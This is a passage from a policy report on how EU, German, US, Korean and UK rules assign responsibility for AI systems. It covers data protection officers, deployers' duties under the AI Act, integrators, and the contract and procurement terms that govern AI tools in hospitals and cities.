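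Belgium's regulator had already fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 on similar grounds in April 2020. Its data protection officer was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. The regulator reasoned that the head of a department decides how it uses personal data, so nobody independent was checking those three departments. A company might find this arrangement sensible, since the jobs need similar skills and all involve looking for problems.

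A drawback of the rule is that the officer cannot have the authority to stop a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, explains in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) that an institution cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to its officer. Doing so would give the officer authority over the purposes and means of processing, and therefore a conflict of interests. Under the hospital network standard of 2010, by contrast, the risk manager both assessed a connection and decided whether to allow it. A data protection officer with the same power would come close to being the decision-maker whom the officer is meant to check. The lack of authority is therefore part of the design, and reformers could not grant it without giving up some of the officer's independence.

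### Should the officer also oversee AI?

The GDPR already brings officers into many AI projects, because many AI systems use personal data. In its guidance, adopted in December 2025, the EDPS tells EU institutions to involve their officers whenever an AI system processes such data. When an institution considers buying or building a generative system, its officer should understand the system's lifecycle, including when it processes personal data, how its inputs and outputs work, and what decisions it makes. The EDPS also asks for comprehensive training and regular updates, because knowledge from 2018 is not enough to give useful advice on this subject.

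Some data protection officers want a larger role. The AI Act does not create an equivalent post, so organisations can choose who oversees their AI. In *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), on the website of EFDPO, the European federation of officers' associations, Vladan Rámiš and František Nonnemann of the Czech association distinguish two jobs that companies advertise as "AI officer". One person, whom they call the "AI evangelist", promotes AI and leads its introduction across the organisation. The other sets limits and checks that the organisation respects them. Rámiš and Nonnemann oppose combining the jobs because one rewards speed and the other caution, and they argue that anyone who holds both will neglect one.

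They consider the data protection officer the natural candidate for the second job. Few organisations can afford a separate full-time overseer, and the officer already has access to top management, knows where data flow through the organisation, and has practice in giving unwelcome advice. Their strongest argument is that officers judge risk by the possible harm to the person affected, as both the GDPR and the AI Act require, while finance and security departments usually judge it by the possible damage to the organisation. Under these laws, a fault that costs a hospital nothing can still count as serious if it harms three patients.

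Abbott would see this as an occupation using an abstract idea to claim a new problem, as doctors did with alcoholism. The federation represents people who would gain work and status from the change, so its site is unlikely to cover the objections, which are considerable.

One problem is a lack of time. Fewer than half of officers were full time in 2023, and a large majority received 24 hours of training a year or less. The EDPB warned then that the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, might take more study time than many officers had in total. Of 69 officers the EDPS surveyed in 2023, 19 were full time. In an example from the EDPS guidance, an officer who has 10% of a working year for the role gets about 20 days. The two annual meetings of the EU institutions' officers can take eight of those days with travel, which leaves 12 for everything else.

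Another limit is that an officer may not have the technical understanding needed to oversee AI, as Rámiš and Nonnemann acknowledge. An officer may not know, for example, how developers test models or how bias enters them. Many officers are lawyers or compliance staff. Some hazards also have little to do with personal data, such as an AI agent deleting part of a company's accounts.

The data protection officer's legal protection does not transfer to the AI governance officer either. Rámiš and Nonnemann, comparing the two roles, note that an AI governance officer should be in a similar position but has no statutory backing for it. A person who holds both posts would therefore be protected only in her work as data protection officer. If she objects that the discharge tool sends notes to a company abroad, her employer cannot legally punish her for it. If she objects that the tool's drafts are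 clinically incomplete, it is less clear whether the law protects her. She could argue that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but she might have to argue it in an employment tribunal.

Combining the roles of data protection officer and AI overseer seems reasonable for a small organisation that would otherwise appoint nobody, provided that it adds paid time. Having the data protection officer also choose and introduce AI tools would probably fail the conflict-of-interest test in the X-FAB case. The EDPS lists managers with operational control over data in IT, compliance and medical services among the posts that typically conflict with the officer's role, and in most organisations these managers buy the AI.

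### Germany prepares to drop its own rule

While officers were claiming new work, Germany, which had developed the role, was moving to require fewer of them. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the German states decided to abolish the national duty to appoint an officer, leaving only the three situations in which the GDPR requires one. The governing coalition returned to the subject in a reform package of July 2026. Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026) reports that the coalition also wants the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR entirely. By the official definition, those are 99.3% of German companies.

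The interior ministry's draft law, dated 27 November 2026, would end the 20-person rule from January 2028. According to *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), on the law blog de lege data, the ministry put the change in the fourth article of a bill on administrative procedure and did not mention it in its announcement. The draft would at the same time end a less well-known rule that requires a company of any size to have an officer if its processing needs an impact assessment. It would also narrow the special protection against dismissal that German law gives in-house officers. Only officers required by EU law would keep that protection, and there is no transitional period.

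There is a fair argument for ending the 20-person rule, because headcount is a poor guide to risk. An office of 25 people who handle little more than invoices needs an officer less than a five-person company that analyses genetic tests. The professional association of German officers (BvD) itself argues that obligations should depend on risk, not size. But the draft also abolishes the rule about impact assessments, which does depend on risk.

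The companies' other duties would stay the same, including keeping records of their processing, reporting breaches and answering requests from people who want to see their data. BvD's *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) argues that the work would pass to managing directors, who would pay lawyers for advice instead. The association has an interest in saying so, but de lege data makes the same point and expects many companies to assume that without an officer they have no data protection duties. Britain made a similar choice in 2022, when ministers dropped the building safety manager role but left the owner's duty in place.

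EU law has changed less so far. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify its digital rules would amend several parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data and its rules on reporting breaches. The articles on data protection officers are not among the amendments listed in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Comments on the proposal dated 30 January 2026 and held by the Council of the EU (2026) include a request that small companies and low-risk processing fall outside the GDPR as far as EU law allows. Those companies would then no longer have to appoint an officer. Hospitals would keep their officers under the German draft, because they process health data on a large scale.

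### What a protected adviser can change

An officer's legal rights matter most when a regulator is willing to enforce them. The Dutch tax administration kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, many of whom did not belong on it. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the administration €3.7 million over the list, including €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the administration's own officer for advice on the risks. No hospital in England has been fined for ignoring a clinical safety officer. But the Dutch fine came after the damage was done, and the EDPB cites the case as an example of how Dutch fines treated the officer's position as a secondary matter. By early 2024 the Dutch regulator had made no decision solely about the officer's position.

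The officers of EU institutions have the strongest protection. An institution may not dismiss its officer without the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which does not accept a reorganisation or the abolition of the post as a reason. EDPS guidance cites two decisions from 2025, concerning the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency, as examples of what can happen when an institution does not get this consent. An officer may also report any concern to the EDPS without telling the institution. The officer cannot impose sanctions, but the EDPS can.

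In the discharge example, a good officer would change what the hospital asked before it signed the contract. The impact assessment would have to describe which notes go to the software firm and the developer, and how long each keeps them. An officer who took accuracy seriously might also ask which parts of the record the tool can read, and could learn that it has no access to the drug chart. If the hospital went ahead anyway, the officer's written advice would make it hard for the chief executive to claim ignorance.

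The officer can do much less after the purchase. The developer can replace the model without changing what personal data the hospital sends, so nobody may think to consult the officer again. The officer also cannot alter a supplier's product. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said when she criticised the coalition's plans that organisations using services such as Microsoft 365 are legally responsible for them although they cannot change how the services use data. She wants the law to make manufacturers design their products to comply from the start. Until it does, an officer who finds a fault in the product can only recommend that the organisation complain to the supplier or stop using it.

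## Whom do current AI rules make responsible?

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the data protection officer. It places nearly all its duties on organisations and lets each one choose which staff carry them out. Most other AI laws work the same way, although a few rules in Britain and the United States name a position or a profession. A rule can assign safety work, the authority to stop a system, or legal duty, but AI rules commonly assign little beyond the legal duty.

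### Providers and deployers

The Act's two main categories are providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, includes the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Either can be a person or an organisation. A doctor who runs her own practice can therefore have a deployer's legal duties, but a doctor employed by a hospital normally doesn't, because the hospital has authority over the system.

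A provider in this sense need not have trained a model. In the discharge example, the software firm is the provider of the tool, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties. The hospital is the deployer, though under Article 25 it could become a provider, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety-related products that EU law already regulates, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The discharge tool is probably in neither group, since the one in Groningen did not qualify as a medical device and drafting clinical letters is not a listed use. If so, the most detailed part of the Act would not address the missing allergy.

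Suppose instead that the hospital buys a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. This use is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

The tool's provider has more duties. It must test the system, document it and manage its risks before sale, and then correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it doesn't comply. It must also have a written "accountability framework" that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for each part of this work. The Act doesn't require most deployers to have one.

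### The duties in Article 26

Under Article 26, the hospital's first duty as deployer is to take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the provider's instructions. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks, maintenance and recommended human oversight, so the provider's staff define much of the hospital's safety work. They have a reason to write cautiously, because a customer that ignores a warning may be the one in breach.

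The hospital must then assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Article 26 does not specify an occupation, and it expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The hospital could choose a recruiter, a personnel manager or an IT analyst. Even for remote biometric identification, where the Act generally requires two people to confirm each match separately, it specifies the qualities they need but not their occupations.

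The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay and suspend the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws.

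This duty to suspend belongs to the hospital as an organisation. The first person to see a problem will probably be a recruiter who notices that the tool ranks nurses trained abroad near the bottom. She may not have the power to suspend the tool, and the manager who does may never hear of the pattern. Article 26 does not specify how the information should reach the manager. The analyst in the discharge example was in the same position as the recruiter.

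The remaining duties are easier to match with existing departments, but the last column is an estimate because the Act does not name any departments.

| Duty | What the hospital must do | Who would probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Make sure the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | Recruitment staff |
| Logs | Keep the records it controls for at least six months | IT department |
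| Notice to staff | Tell workers and their representatives before using the tool on them | Personnel department |
| Notice to applicants | Tell them that the tool helps to make decisions about them | Personnel department |
| Registration | If a public body, not use a tool missing from the EU database | Procurement staff |
| Data protection | Use the provider's information in its impact assessment | Project manager, with the data protection officer's advice |

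Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system from the list. Since July 2026 they have been able to reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but it will probably give data protection officers more drafting to do.

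Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law, so their risk and compliance staff will probably take on the work without other occupations competing for it. Hospitals and councils cannot meet the duty this way, so they are more likely to have to create a new arrangement for monitoring.

An organisation that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

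### What "authority" asks of an employer

The Act does not define authority. The best guide is Article 14, which lists what a provider must enable the people overseeing a system to do. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state.

A recruiter overrides a result when, for example, she interviews an applicant whom the tool ranked 140th. An employer can easily let her do this without asking a manager each time. Interrupting the tool affects every other recruiter and every open vacancy, so an employer will be more reluctant to leave that decision to one member of staff. The employer could reasonably let her take the problem to a manager who can act the same day. If she had to wait for a monthly committee, it would be hard to argue that anyone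 overseeing the tool had the authority to interrupt it.

Authority also depends on time and incentives. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon will follow the ranking whatever her job description allows. If her manager judges her by how fast she fills posts, the time she spends on each override counts against her. The duty to provide "necessary support" arguably covers her workload, but a regulator could check her training certificate much more easily than her workload. Records of how often overseers reject the tool's output would be better evidence, although a low rate could mean either that the tool is good or that the overseer is passive.

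Unlike a data protection officer, the overseer has no special legal protection, so if she stops the tool during a staff shortage, she has to rely on ordinary employment law. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report a breach of the AI Act, so they may not cover her if the tool works badly without breaching it.

Leaving the term open is reasonable because a company with eight employees and a national employment service can't organise oversight in the same way, and an employer usually knows better than a legislator which of its staff understand the work. But it also lets an employer meet the wording by giving the task to someone junior who is unlikely ever to use the power. Hughes's account of "dirty work" suggests that many employers will do this.

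Guidance may settle some of this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, but the Commission has promised later guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What changed in 2026

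Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses, including the recruitment tool, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

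The duty to report serious incidents will start on the same dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Commission has already published draft guidance and a reporting template.

Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, as long as one was lawfully sold before that date. A private clinic could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and have no duties under Article 26 until the supplier significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The text doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a product, which caused the trouble in the discharge example,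 counts as a significant design change.

The amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. The article covers every AI system, including the discharge tool, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators explained that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

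The new version replaced the stricter wording a week before regulators could enforce it. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gives 3 August 2026 as the date when national authorities could begin. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written for the old version, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. A hospital would now find it easier to defend a short online course. But the ward doctor's professional duty to check the letter is as strict as before, and she may still be blamed even if she has never learned that these tools leave things out.

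### Colorado, California and South Korea

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It would have required deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes how business opposition and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI led the state to replace it with a narrower law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026.

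The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The lawsuit could still delay enforcement, because a court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing either law until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the deadline.

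The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to tell people that it uses an AI system covered by the bill and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, to explain the system's part in it. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The deployer designates the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also be trained and must look at the primary evidence without simply defaulting to the system's output.

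This describes a job in more detail than Article 26 does, but again names no occupation. The reviewer's authority is narrower, because they handle one person's case after the decision and have no power over the system. If a reviewer reversed thirty refusals that all had the same cause, the law would not require anyone to investigate the cause. The 2024 act's risk management programmes could have given somebody that task, but the legislature dropped them. As with the building safety manager in England, the dropped requirement was the one that would have needed continuing paid work.

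The companies that supply these systems must describe their known limits and tell deployers about material updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings. Such a warning could have helped the hospital in the discharge example. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include nearly all hospitals, are largely exempt. Colorado also gives the maker of a component a legal defence if another company built the component into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. Cobbe and colleagues described such ignorance as a limit on accountability.

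Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this statement doesn't bind the office later. He asks for a delay of at least a year, or for duties to begin in stages, starting with those of highest impact, such as human review.

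California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer in California can therefore avoid the rules by giving a recruiter real power over the ranking, but an employer in the EU can't avoid its obligations that way. This gives Californian employers a stronger incentive to grant authority than Article 26 does, but it also tempts them to grant it only on paper.

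South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act puts its duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. For "high-impact" uses, such as some in health care and lending, their duties include managing risks and providing for human supervision. An organisation that only uses a finished product in its own work generally counts as a user and has few duties. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, who mainly deals with the authorities and does not oversee the system.

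### Rules that name a person or a profession

In October 2023, President Biden ordered US federal agencies to create the position of chief AI officer. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the White House budget office kept the position in a memorandum that April, M-25-21. The memorandum lists minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, monitoring and trained human overseers, and gave agencies a year to apply them. After that, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the safeguards unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver, which the officer must report to the budget office.

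The officer's most distinctive power is therefore to let a system continue. The memorandum also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so one person holds both jobs that Rámiš and Nonnemann wanted to separate. Many agencies gave the title to an existing chief information officer or chief data officer. A senior manager with a budget can get a project changed more easily than an outside checker can, but the same manager may have to decide whether to suspend a system that she introduced. Congress did not create the position, so a later memorandum could abolish it.

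California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change the treatment on that ground. In Abbott's terms, this protects medicine's existing jurisdiction from insurers' software. The law gives the physician authority over each patient's case, but the insurer still chooses the software and sets how many cases a physician reviews per hour.

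British financial regulation comes closer to giving authority and legal duty to the same person. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm must name an individual for each of its most senior functions and get a regulator to approve each appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority decided against creating a separate AI role, so responsibility for AI falls to existing posts, usually the heads of operations and risk. Since May 2024 the Bank of England has also expected some banks to make a named senior manager accountable for the risks of the models they use, including AI models.

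Such a manager can switch a system off, pay for testing and hire people to do it, powers that England's clinical safety officers usually lack. The personal penalty also gives her a reason to ask awkward questions before a launch, but it may equally lead her to collect signatures from subordinates so that she can later show she took reasonable steps. She is also far from the hazard. A fraud analyst who notices that a model keeps freezing the accounts of customers with foreign names still has to get that news to her through whatever channel the bank has set up.

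## What can integrators and procurement staff control?

Integrators and procurement staff settle much of how an AI system behaves before an overseer or a senior manager has to answer for it. Integrators decide what the system can read, what it may do and what happens when it fails. Procurement staff agree the terms on which the organisation will use it, usually before anyone there has tried it. Both groups work early, when changes are easy to make, and have often moved on to another project by the time somebody notices a fault.

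### What an integrator can change

An integrator rarely changes the model, but much of a system's risk comes from other parts. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) lists changes that could make a finished system more or less risky. Besides changes to the model, they include revising the prompt, adding a data source, connecting an outside tool, replacing a filter and changing a safety threshold.

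The permissions an integrator gives an AI system affect whether staff can catch its mistakes before they cause harm. If the tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs can only rank them, a recruiter can correct a bad ranking in time. If the integrator also lets it send rejection emails, an applicant may receive a mistaken rejection before the recruiter notices the error.

The integrator also chooses the fallback, which is what the system does when the model fails or returns something unusable. In the discharge example, the software firm or the integrator could have added a few lines of ordinary code to copy the patient's allergy field into every letter, whatever the model drafted. This would have protected the woman with the penicillin reaction if the ward had recorded the reaction in that field. It is probably the easiest precaution available in the chain, and neither the ward doctor nor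 the developer could have added it.

Integrators know most about hazards that arise between products. Schnurr imagines a hospital with several AI systems from different suppliers. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a ward monitor uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The supplier of the scoring system then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now means something slightly different, so the monitor may give worse warnings although nobody has changed it. The supplier had planned the update and broken no rule. The integrator who connected the systems knows that the alarms depend on the score, but unless the hospital pays for continuing support, nobody has a reason to tell the integrator about the update.

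### When a buyer becomes the provider

Some of these changes also move legal duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the European Commission's help site for the Act, gives the current text with the July 2026 amendments. Under that text, an integrator or buyer takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

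A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A company that only puts its name on a system can agree by contract that somebody else keeps the duties, but Article 25 has no such option for modifications or new purposes.

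The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since July, Article 25 has specified that this includes technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components, setting out the information and help it will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement resembles the responsibility agreements in the hospital network standard, but it will be compulsory.

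Suppose the hospital builds a recruitment tool instead of buying one. It licenses a general-purpose assistant and hires an integrator, who writes a program that sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed prompt. The program returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each ranking. Schnurr describes the same design and concludes that the company behind the tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company has changed the assistant's purpose without modifying the assistant itself. If the tool goes into use under the hospital's name, the provider is probably the hospital, not the integrator.

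The hospital's personnel department would then have to arrange testing, documentation and risk management for a system that only the integrator understands. It would also need information from the developer but might not get it, because a developer has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The rule about written agreements has no such exemption, so the hospital could still argue that the developer owes it information, even though the developer had told it not to build the tool.

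In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission proposes to treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider rules them out consistently in its contracts, manuals and advertising. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI market it for recruitment. The hospital's legal position could therefore depend on the developer's marketing. If the developer advertises the assistant for hiring, the assistant may already be high-risk, with the developer as its provider. If it consistently rules out hiring, the hospital becomes the provider by building the tool.

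Everyday use is harder to classify. Schnurr considers a company that gives the same assistant to all its employees. Its recruiters still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It isn't clear whether this makes the company a provider. It is also unclear whether a company that bought a finished screening tool becomes a provider when its personnel department uses the supplier's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The answer depends partly on how broadly the supplier wrote its original assessment, so the supplier has some influence over how much work later falls on its customers.

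Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers. The worry is reasonable, because a recruiter who moves a slider is unlikely to know that Article 25 exists. However, large companies would bear some of the burden too, and CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. A different test applies to changes to a general-purpose model itself. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, it depends on whether the modification uses a third of the original computing power, far more than a hospital would use.

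### What the contract moves

Procurement staff and their lawyers can settle many of these questions before anyone signs. For example, they can require the supplier to accept the role of provider. The software firm Unless accepts that role in *EU AI Act compliance*, a contract appendix it updated in June 2026. Published terms more often move risk towards the customer. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software.

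| Clause | AI contracts | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack doesn't report how many AI contracts were in the sample, and large customers often negotiate better terms than vendors publish. The table still shows where AI contracts differ. Software companies have long capped their liability, so the 88% is nothing new. The missing promises are the larger change, because a buyer whose AI tool doesn't do what the manual describes may have no claim for breach of contract.

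A liability cap limits what the customer can recover. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Limitation of Liability Cap* that Anthropic limits its total liability under its commercial terms to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. According to the site's *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI also ties its cap to twelve months' spending. Suppose the hospital pays £30,000 a year for a recruitment tool with such a cap, and then pays £400,000 to settle discrimination claims from rejected nurses. It can recover at most £30,000 from the software firm. The firm can recover from the developer at most what it spent on the model that year, which may be a few thousand pounds. The nurses haven't signed either contract, so the caps don't limit what they can claim, and some rejected applicants have sued the software vendor directly.

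*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools and finds that the providers consistently make users responsible for whether the output is correct and lawful. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a particular kind of claim. It covers claims that a customer's use of the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions. Treude quotes one of OpenAI's exceptions, which removes the protection if customers "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". An integrator who switches off a filter because it blocks ordinary medical words could therefore cancel an indemnity that the procurement staff had relied on, and neither might realise it.

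Indemnities for biased or inaccurate output are harder to get. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to ask for one anyway, since a vendor that refuses may agree to detect bias or provide for human review instead. This seems good advice, because a hospital gains more from a tool that someone checks than from a right to compensation afterwards. An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, and *AI Insurance Gap*, from the law firm Honigman, warns that insurers have begun to limit or exclude losses from AI. At Grenfell, insurance reportedly kept a consultancy out of a safety role, but an AI vendor can sign a contract accepting liability without having insurance to cover it.

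Use restrictions list what the customer may not do with the product. They prevent some harm, but they also help a supplier argue that a harmful use was the customer's choice. The *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026), from IPO, an American association of intellectual property owners, treats prohibited uses separately from liability between supplier and customer, to outsiders, and to regulators. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* recommends that the contract specify who pays regulatory penalties.

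Audit rights let the customer inspect records or have someone else do so. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a seller of contract software, lists them as becoming standard, along with change management and incident reporting clauses. It lists accuracy warranties and liability for statements the AI invents as still in dispute. If that is right, buyers can get the right to inspect records more easily than the right to compensation for false output.

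Notice of updates would have helped most in the discharge example. Under its services agreement, OpenAI can update its services and promises an email if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. The newer model in the example wrote shorter and better letters, so its developer would have had no reason to think the update had reduced functionality. A hospital needs a clause that requires notice of every model change, even one the supplier considers an improvement, and enough time to test the new model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends keeping a file on each provider and updating it whenever the model version changes.

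Most buyers will not get all this. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the big providers' take-it-or-leave-it terms. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin broadly agrees with their analysis but replies that negotiating a separate contract for every link in a chain that changes so often would also be difficult. A developer with thousands of customers can't promise each of them a different update schedule. The software firm between the developer and the hospital has fewer customers and more reason to please the hospital, so procurement staff should probably focus on negotiating with that firm.

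### How AI reaches American cities

Contract terms matter only if somebody negotiates a contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The formal process begins with a request for proposals, which describes what the city needs, and vendors then compete. In one city, about ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

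Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI does not arrive this way. Employees can buy cheap products with a government purchasing card, because many cities require a full competition only above a certain price. Some tools are free, and companies or universities donate others. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without reopening its terms. Vendors add AI features to software the city already has. One IT director said the city had little control over purchases below the threshold, and little knowledge of them. Another city sent every acquisition through a central review, including gifts.

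An employee who signs up with a card accepts the vendor's standard terms on the city's behalf. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's perspective. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality, availability or suitability for both paying and free users.

When a city did use a formal purchasing process, its staff often didn't know what to ask. One procurement specialist said she didn't really know the risks of AI and so could not protect the city from them. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. A privacy specialist could ask for a model's R-squared, a measure of how well its predictions fit the data, but had no way to judge whether the number was good. Ordinary software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility, and reviewers mostly assumed that a product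 did what its maker intended.

Several vendors also refused to provide accuracy figures for different groups of residents or to say whether they would train their models on city data, often citing intellectual property. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a system, and some English hospitals had to sign before they could read a manufacturer's safety documents. Three interviewees regretted contract terms they had agreed to before the harm appeared. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

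The sample leans towards large cities and was recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show what share of AI avoids formal purchasing. Small towns, with fewer specialists, are probably in a weaker position. The interviews are also more than two years old, and several of the cities were writing their first AI rules at the time.

### Can purchasing work as a safety gate?

The best argument for making purchasing the checkpoint is that a buyer has the most influence before signing, and a refusal at that point harms nobody. Cities have also begun to pool their expertise through the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that publishes a fact sheet of questions for vendors and a model agreement requiring them to report and fix incidents. Several of the cities had borrowed parts of these documents.

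However, buyers who can't interpret the answers may approve a bad product with more confidence than before. Many also lack bargaining power, particularly once the city relies on a vendor's software throughout its work. Six interviewees described struggling to turn off AI features in business software they depended on.

In the interviews, the authority to refuse a purchase seems to have mattered more than technical expertise, and a city can grant that authority with a policy. A vendor told an IT director, whom the study calls Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Her city had made AI review compulsory and treated that answer as unacceptable, so she cancelled the purchase. She did not need to understand the model to make that decision. In other cities, reviewers had similar doubts but no power over the final decision, and many of those purchases went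 ahead.

A purchasing check like Rebecca's screens out secretive vendors, but it would not have stopped the discharge tool. An update introduced the fault after the sale, so the supplier could have answered every question honestly when the tool was sold. At purchase, procurement staff can only guard against such faults by securing notice of updates, a right to test them and a way out of the contract.

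### Is either occupation claiming the work?

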